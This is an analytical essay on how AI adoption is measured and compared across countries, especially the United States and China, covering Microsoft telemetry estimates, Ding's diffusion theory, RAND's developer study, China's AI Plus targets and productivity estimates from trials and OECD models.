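The researchers start with telemetry, the diagnostic data that computers send back to Microsoft. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the data come from more than a billion Windows devices. The researchers can identify visits to 19 AI sites and apps in these records, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. This seems to mean use of the Microsoft product rather than AI, since the stated reason is that light users may do most of their computing on another device and would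 pull the AI share down. The result is the share of active Microsoft users who use AI.

Many people choose not to send telemetry. Where fewer people than average send it, the researchers mix the country's figure with the global one:

adjusted share = r × country's share + (1 − r) × global share

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average. If a country's opt-in rate is a quarter of the global average, r is 0.25 and the global figure gets three quarters of the weight.

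The next adjustment accounts for people who have no computer. The researchers divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to estimate the number of PCs and tablets in the country, then divide that by the working-age population. They rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Multiplying by this factor turns a share of Microsoft users into a share of the working-age population. The factor is only a rough stand-in for computer ownership, because it depends partly on how many devices other countries have.

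Finally, they add phone users. They assume people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as their web browsing, so they multiply the computer share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. They then subtract the people they would otherwise count twice.

Suppose that 20% of a country's active Microsoft users use AI, that its device factor is 0.5, and that its phones generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as its computers. Then 10% of working-age people use AI on a computer and 15% use it on a phone. If using AI on one device doesn't change a person's likelihood of using it on the other, 1.5% do both (0.10 × 0.15), and the AI User Share is 10 + 15 − 1.5 = 23.5%. But if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true share would be 15%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is probably larger than they assume,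 which would make their estimates somewhat too high.

Multiplying the final share by the working-age population gives the number of users.

### Why the measure may fit China badly

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's telemetry is limited for parts of China, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning beside its copy of the data. Chinese records must still have had a good deal of weight in Microsoft's estimate for China, which more than doubled after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 while the American estimate stayed at about 25%. So although China's 15.4% is close to the global average of 15%, it seems unlikely to be based mostly on that average.

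The list of AI services is a more serious problem. It includes DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but leaves out Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Moonshot's Kimi. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives a list for Microsoft's early 2026 figures that has the same omissions. This measure therefore does not count someone who uses only Doubao as an AI user.

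The estimate is even less certain because the researchers infer AI use on phones from data on computers and general web traffic, rather than observing it directly. If Chinese people use chatbots mainly through phone apps, their visits to AI sites on Windows computers are a poor guide to how many of them use AI.

Microsoft's researchers also published two figures for China in the same paper. They list its share as 15.4% in the country table but write in the text that it had reached 20%, or more than 195 million people. The figures probably differ because the table pools data going back to late 2024, when China's share was about 8%, while the 20% is an average over the most recent three months. Neither figure is a mistake, but a pooled figure is already out of date when it is published if a country's use has more than doubled in a few months.

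### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

AI developers can measure the use of their own chatbots directly instead of estimating it from website visits. Anthropic calculates an index by dividing a country's share of all conversations with its model Claude by the country's share of the working-age population. Appel and colleagues calculated this index from a million conversations in one week of August 2025. The United States had 21.6% of the conversations, 3.62 times its share of the working-age population. Israel had the highest index, at 7.

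The index counts conversations, so a programmer who starts 30 a day adds as much as 30 people who start one each. OpenAI also measures the amount of use, but according to Murugan and colleagues, it publishes only each country's rank by ChatGPT messages per person. Two countries with adjacent ranks could have almost the same use per person, or one could have twice as much as the other.

The choice of measure can reverse the order of two countries. On Microsoft's measure, 40.9% of working-age people in France use AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. On Anthropic's index, France scores 1.94, not much more than half the American figure. Microsoft counts people who use any of the 19 services, one of which is French, while Anthropic measures how much people use one American service, Claude. AI use may therefore be more common in France even though Americans use Claude more.

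Neither company's data can settle the comparison with China, because neither offers its chatbot there. Anthropic also leaves out conversations that arrive through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, so its figures omit people in China who reach Claude that way. America's share of conversations and its index score together imply a baseline of about 3.7 billion working-age people. The world has more than 5 billion, so Anthropic seems to have excluded countries where Claude is unavailable, such as China. Including them would raise America's index score.

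### Three comparisons of the United States and China

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites three comparisons that contradict one another. One comes from a survey of organisations by the American software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, another from a survey of Greater China and North America by the consulting firm McKinsey, and the third from Microsoft's AI User Share.

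| Source and date | What it measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

China leads in the first comparison, the two countries tie in the second, and the United States leads in the third. Even the SAS survey alone doesn't support a single conclusion, because American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI.

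SAS's sample was also unusual. Its American figure was at least six times the Census Bureau's rate for US firms, which was still below 10% a year later. SAS probably surveyed mainly larger organisations, and may have done so to a different degree in China. The two American figures differ by much more than the 18 points between SAS's American and Chinese figures, so a modest difference in sampling between the countries could have produced China's lead.

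McKinsey's detailed figures are easy to misread. CSIS reports that 25% of respondents in Greater China and 15% in North America used AI regularly for work, while another 31% and 42% used it for both work and personal purposes. These add up to the totals of 56% and 57%, so the 25% and 15% must be people who used AI only for work. Quoting them alone would suggest that Chinese workers were far ahead, when almost the same share in both regions used AI for work. The regions also don't exactly match the two countries, since "Greater China" usually includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and "North America" includes Canada.

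All three comparisons are now old. SAS ran its survey before DeepSeek's release, and Chinese use jumped afterward, so the 2024 result is a weak guide to 2026. CSIS also cites SAS and Coleman Parkes for a later figure of 86% of companies investing in AI, but that covers companies in general, and a company can invest in AI before anyone there uses it. Microsoft's estimate for the United States rose from 26.3% to 31.3% by the first quarter of 2026, which moved the country from 24th to 21st in the world in a single quarter. Comparing that 31.3% with China's 15.4% would be unfair, because the Chinese figure pools data that go back to 2024.

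Microsoft's comparison is the best of the three for measuring individual use because it is the only one that tries to cover the whole working-age population. It suggests that a larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, though the Chinese figure has a large margin of error. For firms, a survey that asked comparable samples in both countries the same question would be more useful than either of the older surveys.

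An American lead per person would not be surprising, because richer countries generally use more AI. Misra and colleagues find a strong correlation between a country's AI User Share and its income per person. China's share of 15.4% is not far from those of Mexico (16.7%) and Malaysia (18.3%), which have similar incomes, while the United States is below the level its income would predict. Murugan and colleagues find a similar link with income in all three companies' data, and they find that office work matters too. They have no comparable job data for China, but a country with more of its people in factories and on farms would probably have fewer chatbot users even if its office workers were just as keen on AI.

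### Rates, totals and robots

Microsoft's figures put the United States ahead or China ahead, depending on whether one compares rates or totals. There are about 220 million working-age people in the United States and 977 million in China. Multiplying by the rates gives CSIS's estimates of the number of users:

United States: 26.3% × 220 million ≈ 57.9 million

China: 15.4% × 977 million ≈ 150.4 million

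A working-age American is 1.7 times as likely to use AI, but China has 2.6 times as many users.

A large total number of users benefits companies that learn from users' feedback or sell them subscriptions. The share of people who use AI matters more for claims about how far AI could raise output per worker, because 150 million users are a much smaller part of China's workforce than they would be of America's. Neither number shows whose technology people use.

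China would need about 257 million users to match the American rate of 26.3%, which is 106 million more than Microsoft's estimate implies. The American lead per person would disappear if an additional 106 million working-age people in China used Doubao, Kimi or other unlisted services and none of the listed ones. It would take a much larger error to reverse China's lead in total users, because its rate would have to be below 6% for the United States to have more users.

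China's lead over the United States in industrial robots is much smaller when measured per working-age person. In 2024, according to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 robots operating in its factories, more than five times the 393,700 in the United States. But China also has more than four times as many working-age people. It had 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people, compared with 1.8 in the United States.

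Robots work in factories, so the number of factory workers is a better denominator. The United States has about 13 million manufacturing workers, which gives roughly 300 robots for every 10,000. China would have the same ratio with about 67 million. Chinese employment figures that cover only larger urban employers fall well below 67 million, and figures that include small private factories are well above it. Switching from the narrower figures to the broader ones can therefore move China from ahead of the United States to behind it in robots per worker, even if the number of robots stays the same.

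Even with the right denominator, these are counts of robots, not AI. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement adds as much to the total as a machine that uses a camera and a trained model to pick loose parts out of a bin.

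## How deeply AI is used and how far it spreads through an economy

In the six months to December 2025, 602 million people in China used a generative AI product, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch. Because it covers six months, that count includes people who hardly ever use AI. Microsoft's method gives about 150 million, but it leaves out Doubao. Neither count measures how often people use AI or what they use it for.

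Occasional users can outnumber regular ones. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) cites an April 2024 survey of six countries in which 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese used ChatGPT daily. Many respondents had tried generative AI only once or twice. Even in late 2026, fewer than a third of American employees who used AI at work used it daily, according to Gallup's figures.

### Hours, tokens, tasks and working systems

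Hours of use can be a misleading measure of how deeply AI is used, because people may spend more time on a tool when its output is bad. A translator who spends three hours repairing a poor machine draft logs more time than one who spends 20 minutes checking a good draft. Hours of use also leave out work that agents do unattended, such as reconciling a company's accounts overnight.

AI companies count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The total includes work that agents do overnight, but it includes wasted work as well as useful work. If one agent fixes a software bug using 50,000 tokens and another uses 500,000 without fixing anything, the failed attempt adds ten times as much to the total.

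Inefficient agents can inflate the count surprisingly quickly. If an agent produces 1,000 tokens of notes and results at each step, and rereads everything so far before it goes on, then over n steps it reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n × (n + 1)

tokens. That is about 1.3 million for 50 steps and 5 million for 100. An agent that takes twice as many steps to reach the same result therefore uses about four times as many tokens.

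OpenRouter gives software developers access to more than 300 AI models from different companies. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) describes a study by the American research organisation RAND, which looked at the tokens going to the most popular models there. At the end of 2024, American models had 85–90% of these tokens and Chinese models almost none. By April 2026 the two countries were level. RAND attributes much of the change to low prices combined with performance close to the frontier, according to Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), another account of the study.

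This is good evidence that developers like Chinese models, but it doesn't show that China uses AI more deeply, because a startup in Texas that runs DeepSeek through OpenRouter adds to the Chinese total. The token share also overstates Chinese models' share of revenue, since they cost a quarter to a fifth as much as American models of the same measured ability. At a quarter of the price, half of the tokens would bring in a fifth of the revenue. People who compare prices on OpenRouter are also unusual customers. In January 2026, a separate RAND study of worldwide web traffic put the Chinese models' share at 13%, up from 3%.

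The share of a person's tasks that involve AI shows the range of their use more clearly, but tasks differ in size. A nurse who uses AI for five of the 20 tasks in her job description scores 25%, even if those five are forms that take her an hour a week. She would get the same score whether AI drafted one sentence of each form or completed the whole form.

An analyst can separate trials from routine operation by counting systems in production, meaning those an organisation relies on in its ordinary work. The distinction can change a ranking, as it did in the 2024 SAS survey, where China led in use but not in full implementation. However, a count of systems gives a tool that summarises one committee's minutes the same weight as one that routes every parcel in the country. It may also include systems that are still running but that staff no longer use.

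Reorganised work is the hardest to measure, and the best indicators are probably specific to an industry. An insurer might report the share of claims it settles without an employee handling them. That would reveal much more than its number of AI licences, but the insurer could raise the share by sending only the easy claims to the AI, or by not counting the employees who deal with complaints.

### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

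These measures describe people and organisations. For a whole country, it also matters whether deep use stays in a few software companies or reaches hospitals, building firms and car-parts suppliers. The best-known theory of why this matters comes from Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who separates *innovation capacity*, a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, from *diffusion capacity*, its ability to spread those advances through its economy.

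Inventing a technology and spreading it through an economy usually go together. Ding (2023), in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, points out that inventors have a head start in adopting their own methods, and that some of the know-how is hard to learn from a distance. But a country can be good at one and bad at the other. Diffusion depends on factors such as trade, broad education and institutions that pass technology from laboratories to firms, and latecomers can sometimes adopt a technology faster than its pioneers did. Most countries rely largely on ideas from abroad. One estimate that Ding cites attributes 93% of the productivity gains in a group of rich countries to foreign knowledge.

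In his view, diffusion matters most for *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity, which keep improving for a long time, have uses in many industries, and depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity raised productivity only once manufacturers had reorganised their factories around it and other companies had invented things like refrigerators and washing machines. No single firm or sector can do all of that. If AI is a technology of this kind, a country with excellent laboratories but mediocre factories would get only a small part of the benefit, and would have to wait for it, since the gains come after the reorganisation.

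Ding limits the claim to long-run economic growth. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that innovation may be the better guide to prestige, control of supply chains and military power. He qualified the point about military power, because an army that fields an advanced system first may be slow to equip the rest of its units.

### The Soviet Union and the United States as tests

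*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) tests the theory on two rising powers. One is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970, which innovated a lot but had little diffusion. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Many observers expected it to become the leading technological power.

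Evidence against this was available at the time. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, an essay published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that the average technology in use in every major branch of Soviet industry was behind that of the United States and Western Europe. He also cites a comparison of several countries across nine areas of technology, in which the Soviet Union ranked first in pioneering innovations and last in adopting them widely. Soviet productivity growth had slowed by the 1970s.

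The United States between 1870 and 1914 is the opposite case. Ding argues that it excelled at adapting machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, to almost every branch of industry, and that it didn't owe its rise to dominating the period's great inventions in electricity and chemicals. With accurate machine tools, a factory could make interchangeable parts, so any trigger fitted any rifle without being filed by hand. American growth stayed ahead of Britain's and Germany's.

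Ding's theory fits both cases, whereas a ranking by research spending would have been badly wrong about the Soviet Union. But the Soviet case is weaker support than it looks. Central planning gave managers little reason to adopt anything new, but it also harmed growth in many other ways, so poor diffusion can't explain the whole slowdown. The American case has a similar problem, since the economy had a large home market and abundant resources as well as machine tools. Ding's book adds evidence from Germany and Japan, but a handful of great powers is too few to separate one cause of growth from all the others.

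### Ding's finding on China

Ding measured innovation and diffusion in China using the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization. He sorted its indicators into two groups, placing, for example, the research budgets of a country's top three firms under innovation and links between businesses and universities under diffusion. He then averaged each country's world ranks on the indicators in each group.

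| Average world rank (lower is better) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Diffusion capacity | 26.9 | 47.2 |

China's average rank was nearly level with that of the United States in innovation but about 20 places lower in diffusion. Ding concluded in February 2023 that China had a "diffusion deficit" and was far from being a science and technology superpower. Averaging ranks is crude, since 27th and 47th place may be close together or far apart. The indicators also describe conditions that should help technology spread, rather than how far it has spread.

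Ding therefore added evidence on particular technologies. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, through which many firms get their AI, and the Chinese rate was less than half that. On an international index of access to information technology, the United States ranked 16th and China 83rd. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Ding uses this count as a rough measure of where ordinary AI engineers, rather than stars, could get decent training.

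In a November 2024 essay, Ding applied the argument to large language models. A Chinese technology publication had found that many companies weren't really using them, because the models did poorly on specialised industrial work, cost a lot to adapt and were hard to compare. Ding also expected censorship rules to slow the release of chatbots, although the government had already relaxed some of those rules.

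Nearly all of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and all of it predates the jump in Chinese AI use after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. The index that ranked China 83rd came out in 2017, and the figures on universities are from 2020 and 2021.

### The case that China now deploys faster

Three years after hearing from Ding in 2023, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published a paper with a very different emphasis. *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese companies deploy AI cheaply in factories, logistics networks and robots, and that this reinforces China's industrial dominance. By July 2026, the market research firm Counterpoint was selling a report called *Measuring China’s AI Diffusion Velocity Lead Over the US* (2026).

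Some recent numbers do support them. The number of generative AI users in China rose by 353 million during 2025 to 602 million, taking their share of the population from about 18% to 43%. In the United States, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that the share of working-age adults using generative AI rose by roughly ten percentage points in a year, to 54.6%. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is still behind, but the Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, not just working-age adults. If all 602 million Chinese users were of working age, they would make up 62% of that group. Some are children or pensioners, so the true share is lower and could be above or below the American one.

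Ding's evidence on industrial robots is even more out of date. He listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, using sources from 2019 and 2020. But in 2024, China accounted for 54% of the world's new installations, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Many of those robots contain no AI, however.

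Public investment is also supporting this trend. Harvard D3 reports that the city government of Liuzhou, a centre of car manufacturing, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local supply chain. The investment reflects the city's hopes, but the robots may or may not prove useful on the production line.

The evidence that China trails in adoption also has faults. The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, even though over 90% of China's population is online. But American chatbots have users in much of the world, so this is weak evidence of how widely Americans use AI. The Wire China acknowledges that the comparison also misses companies that download Qwen or DeepSeek and run it on their own machines. Another widely shared comparison put AI adoption at 78% of American companies and at most 15% of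 Chinese ones. Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, traced the American figure to McKinsey in *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* but could find no source for the Chinese one, even though it would have supported his argument.

China probably spread AI faster than the United States in 2025, measured by the number of people who have used it at all. It is much less clear whether ordinary Chinese firms also use it more deeply in their routine work. Ding still expects the contest to take decades. He told the South China Morning Post in early 2026, in an interview reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), that a "diffusion marathon" would determine the winner. On that view, neither one year of fast growth nor a deficit measured in 2020 is strong evidence of who will win. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* contrasts the same marathon with the view, common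 among national security officials, that the contest is a sprint to artificial general intelligence and will be over in a few years. If that second view is right about the timing, Ding's historical cases are a poor guide, because both took decades.

### What AI developers are building

RAND's August 2026 study, the source of the OpenRouter figures, mainly examined which companies develop AI in the two countries and what they make. According to Huxiu's accounts, the researchers began with 26,629 candidates that had hired machine learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared in model rankings. They kept only profit-making companies headquartered in either country that trained or developed their own models. That left 743 American and 438 Chinese firms.

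In both countries, 19% of the firms build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, and similar shares use each of the main technical designs. But the firms' products are very different. The numbers of firms below are approximate because they come from multiplying RAND's rounded percentages by its totals.

| Product or target industry | US share | Chinese share | US firms | Chinese firms |
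|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% | 14% | 52 | 61 |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Health and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Scientific research | 10% | 5% | 74 | 22 |
| Cybersecurity | 7% | 3% | 52 | 13 |

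Chinese AI developers are twice as likely as American ones to target manufacturing, but RAND found so many more American firms that the two countries have nearly the same number working in manufacturing, transport and energy. China's clearest lead is in humanoid robots, and America's is in health.

The study probably missed more firms in China because its evidence was mostly in English, and much Chinese AI development happens inside banks, power companies and other state enterprises that publish little about it. The researchers screened candidates with a language model, which they told to reject any firm if the model's reasons included words like "possibly" or "seems". A company with little public information would have had trouble passing. People checked only 25 of the results.

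Even a perfect list of AI developers would not show who uses AI. A company can build inspection software for factories and have no customers, or sell all of it abroad. RAND's list also counts a five-person startup the same as Google. Most importantly, RAND excluded companies that only integrate other firms' models. Those companies do much of the work of bringing AI into places like breweries and hospitals, so a country could be excellent at spreading AI through its economy and still have few firms in the dataset.

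The closest thing to evidence of use in the data is the share of developers that build AI only for their own use, which is 16% of 438 in China and 10% of 743 in the United States, or a little over 70 firms in each country. These figures don't show how much of these firms' work depends on the AI they built. More than half of the Chinese developers belong to a larger group whose main business isn't AI, such as a carmaker or an electricity grid, compared with 29% of the American ones. Developers in such groups can try AI in the group's own operations, such as a carmaker's factory.

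### The 70% target

China's government has set numerical targets for AI diffusion. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council's next target is more than 90% by 2030. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* calls the targets lofty.

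The plan doesn't make clear what the 70% is a percentage of, so it is hard to know how ambitious the targets are. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* takes it to mean 70% of people in China. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes it as integration across key sectors and notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration. It could also mean the share of devices in use that have AI built in. Phone makers could then get most of the way to the target by including an assistant in every new model, even if owners never opened it.

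If the target refers to people, and a single use in six months is enough, China may well meet it. Seventy percent of the population is about 985 million people, 383 million more than had used generative AI by the end of 2025. China added almost that many users in 2025. If the target instead means that 70% of firms run agents in their daily operations, the user count doesn't show how close China is.

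The ministry, provinces or device makers that report the result will have considerable freedom to choose among these readings. Harvard D3 describes how local governments quickly turn central targets into their own mandates, and an official with a mandate has a reason to count generously. Officials could easily inflate the register of generative AI services, which had 1,177 entries by early 2026, nearly a quarter of them linked to the state. A city can add to it by registering a service that nobody needs. The idle data centres of 2025 show that local governments can build AI capacity well ahead of demand.

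None of this is evidence that anyone has inflated the AI Plus figures. A better test will come when officials publish them, because real growth in use should also raise token volumes, paid subscriptions and firms' spending on AI services. If reported penetration rose from 40% to 70% while those measures barely moved, the most likely explanation would be that the definition of penetration accounted for most of the increase.

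## From using AI to economic results

Even if China met its 70% target in the most demanding sense, with most of its firms using agents every day, the figure wouldn't measure how much the economy had gained. To estimate the gain, economists also need to know how much of an economy's work AI can help with and how much it saves on that work. Most national estimates multiply these two numbers by an adoption rate.

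### The formula behind most estimates

productivity gain ≈ share of costs in affected tasks × share of those tasks done with AI × average cost saving

Suppose an economy spends $100 to produce its output, and $20 of that pays for tasks that AI can help with, such as drafting letters and checking invoices. If people use AI for half of those tasks, it affects $10 of costs. If AI makes that work 10% cheaper, it saves $1. The economy can now produce the same output for $99, or about 1% more output for the original $100.

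*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates AI's effect on productivity using a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of total costs. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 20% of American tasks by value, that firms would find it profitable to use for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut costs on the tasks where they used it by a little over 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

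Two hypothetical countries show how adoption can mislead.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs in affected tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 50% | 25% |
| Average cost saving | 10% | 30% |
| Productivity gain | 1.0% | 2.25% |

Country B gains more than twice as much as Country A with half the adoption. Country A couldn't catch up by adopting more, because it would gain only 2% even if it used AI for every affected task.

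The formula works only if people put the time they save to equally valuable use. If a clerk finishes her work at three o'clock and then waits until five, her employer has saved nothing. The cost saving also has to be net of what the AI costs and hold for all the tasks done with AI. Firms usually start where AI helps most, so early users may save more than later ones.

The formula also treats each task as if it could speed up independently. If AI prepares a loan application in ten minutes instead of two hours, but the credit committee still meets only on Thursdays, the bank may not make any more loans. Murugan and colleagues note this objection to averaging over tasks: two occupations with the same average can gain very different amounts if one contains such a bottleneck. The formula errs in the other direction by leaving out new products, such as a drug that nobody could have found without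 AI, because they don't make an existing task cheaper.

Uncertainty about the three inputs multiplies too. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the highest possible estimate is more than 11 times the lowest. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used a framework similar to Acemoglu's, estimated that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual growth.

The productivity gain from AI is a change in level, so its effect on annual growth depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A 10% gain adds about one percentage point a year if it arrives over ten years, and about 0.4 points if it takes 25. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies.

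### How much of the work AI can help with

To estimate how much work AI could affect, researchers usually start from lists of the tasks in each occupation. They judge whether AI could make each task much faster, then add up the results using data on how many people do each job. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI could help with 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, software, media and professional services, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The higher figures assume additional software built around the AI models.

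Counting workers instead of wages can understate the share of work affected by AI, because white-collar workers tend to earn more. Murugan and colleagues report that white-collar jobs account for 61% of employment but 74% of wages in the United States, and 14% of employment but 30% of wages in India. Across the countries they studied, which do not include China, the share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in how much of the work AI could help with.

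The method may be a poor fit for China. Filippucci and colleagues use scores based on what language models could do in 2023, with or without extra software, so work with physical objects scores low. Yet 30% of the Chinese AI developers in RAND's study target manufacturing. If AI that inspects parts or guides robots saves factories a lot of money, these scores will understate how much China could gain.

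Adoption is also hard to measure as a share of tasks, which the formula requires. National statistics, such as the one that counts a quarter of American firms as AI users, give a share of firms. Filippucci and colleagues try to count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business, and assume that those firms use it for every task it can help with. Few firms are likely to use AI that widely, so this probably overstates how much those firms use it.

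### What AI saves on a task

The strongest evidence on savings comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write the same small web server. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing assignments. Cui and colleagues (2025) studied 4,867 software developers at three companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) compared about 5,000 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, without random assignment.

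These studies report their results in different units. Cutting the time per task by 50% doubles output per hour, so a 50% time saving is a 100% productivity gain. The last column below converts all the results to time per task.

| Study | Work | Reported result | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One programming task | 56% less time | −56% |
| Noy and Zhang | Short writing tasks | 40% less time | −40% |
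| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary software work | 26% more tasks completed | about −21% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support | 15% more issues resolved per hour | about −13% |

The savings are largest on isolated assignments and smaller in ordinary jobs, where people also attend meetings, wait for colleagues and deal with unusual cases. The customer support study also found larger gains for less experienced workers, so an employer with mostly experienced staff can expect smaller gains.

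AI can also slow people down without their noticing. In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks in software projects that they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The AI tools were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The misjudgement still matters because most evidence from firms consists of people's own estimates. METR later had trouble repeating the experiment because many developers didn't want to work without AI, and a trial without the keenest users may understate how much AI helps them.

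In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used Anthropic's model, Claude, to estimate time savings across a much wider range of work. They gave Claude 100,000 of its own conversations with users and asked how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 1.4 hours, and Claude estimated that AI had cut this by 80%. If the whole economy used AI for all of these tasks, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years.

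This 80% is much higher than any of the trials found. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, not far below the 0.50 for developers' own estimates. But Claude tended to overestimate how long tasks take, which would inflate the savings. The researchers also couldn't see how long people spent checking and correcting the work after the conversation. And people are more likely to bring Claude the tasks it does well.

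Anthropic later cut the 1.8% estimate by about half after taking failures into account, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When businesses connected Claude to their own software, it succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and 45% of those that would take over five hours. Failures like these can greatly reduce the time saved. If an attempt with AI takes 20% of the normal time, but 40% of attempts fail and a person must then do the whole task by hand, the average task takes 20% + 40% = 60% of the normal time, so the saving falls from 80% to 40%.

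### Why the OECD's estimates differ between countries

Filippucci and colleagues, economists at the OECD, apply the formula to the G7 countries. They estimate that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom over ten years, and between 0.2 and 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The low end of each range assumes slow adoption of basic AI, and the high end assumes rapid adoption of more capable AI. At the high end, AI would raise productivity over the decade by about 14% in the United States and about 8% in Japan.

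These are large effects by recent standards. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). The most optimistic American figure would also be comparable to what computers and communications technology contributed during the 1990s boom, which researchers put at 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

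These estimates differ between countries partly because their economies produce different things. The five sectors that AI could help most make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23% of the British one, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. Adoption explains much of the rest. Filippucci and colleagues expect 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany to use AI intensively by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. Germany therefore has high expected adoption, but its mix of industries stands to gain less from AI.

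The average saving has little effect on how the countries rank. Filippucci and colleagues take a 30% saving from the three trials with the most precise results and apply it to capital costs as well as wages, while Acemoglu applies a similar saving to wages alone. Including capital costs roughly doubles the saving and explains much of the gap between their estimates. But the trials can't show whether Japanese firms will get more out of AI than American ones, so the ranking mostly reflects differences in industries and adoption. If one country's firms were much better at using AI, as American firms were at using computers compared with European ones, the OECD's method would largely miss the difference.

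A country can also benefit from other countries' use of AI. *AI meets trade* (2026), another OECD paper, adds international trade to the calculation for OECD and G20 economies. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, and countries that are slow to adopt it still gain from cheaper imports. For example, a Brazilian hospital would benefit from lower American software prices even if it never used AI itself.

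### What firms report

Most companies that use AI don't yet attribute any profit to it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's annual survey. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI for at least one business function, and 80% said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

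Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity. If every law firm in a city halves the cost of drafting a contract, competition may force them all to cut their fees, so productivity rises and clients gain but profits stay the same. Survey respondents may also overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's study did. McKinsey finds that the most successful companies in its survey tend to redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. That fits the argument for deeper use, although well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

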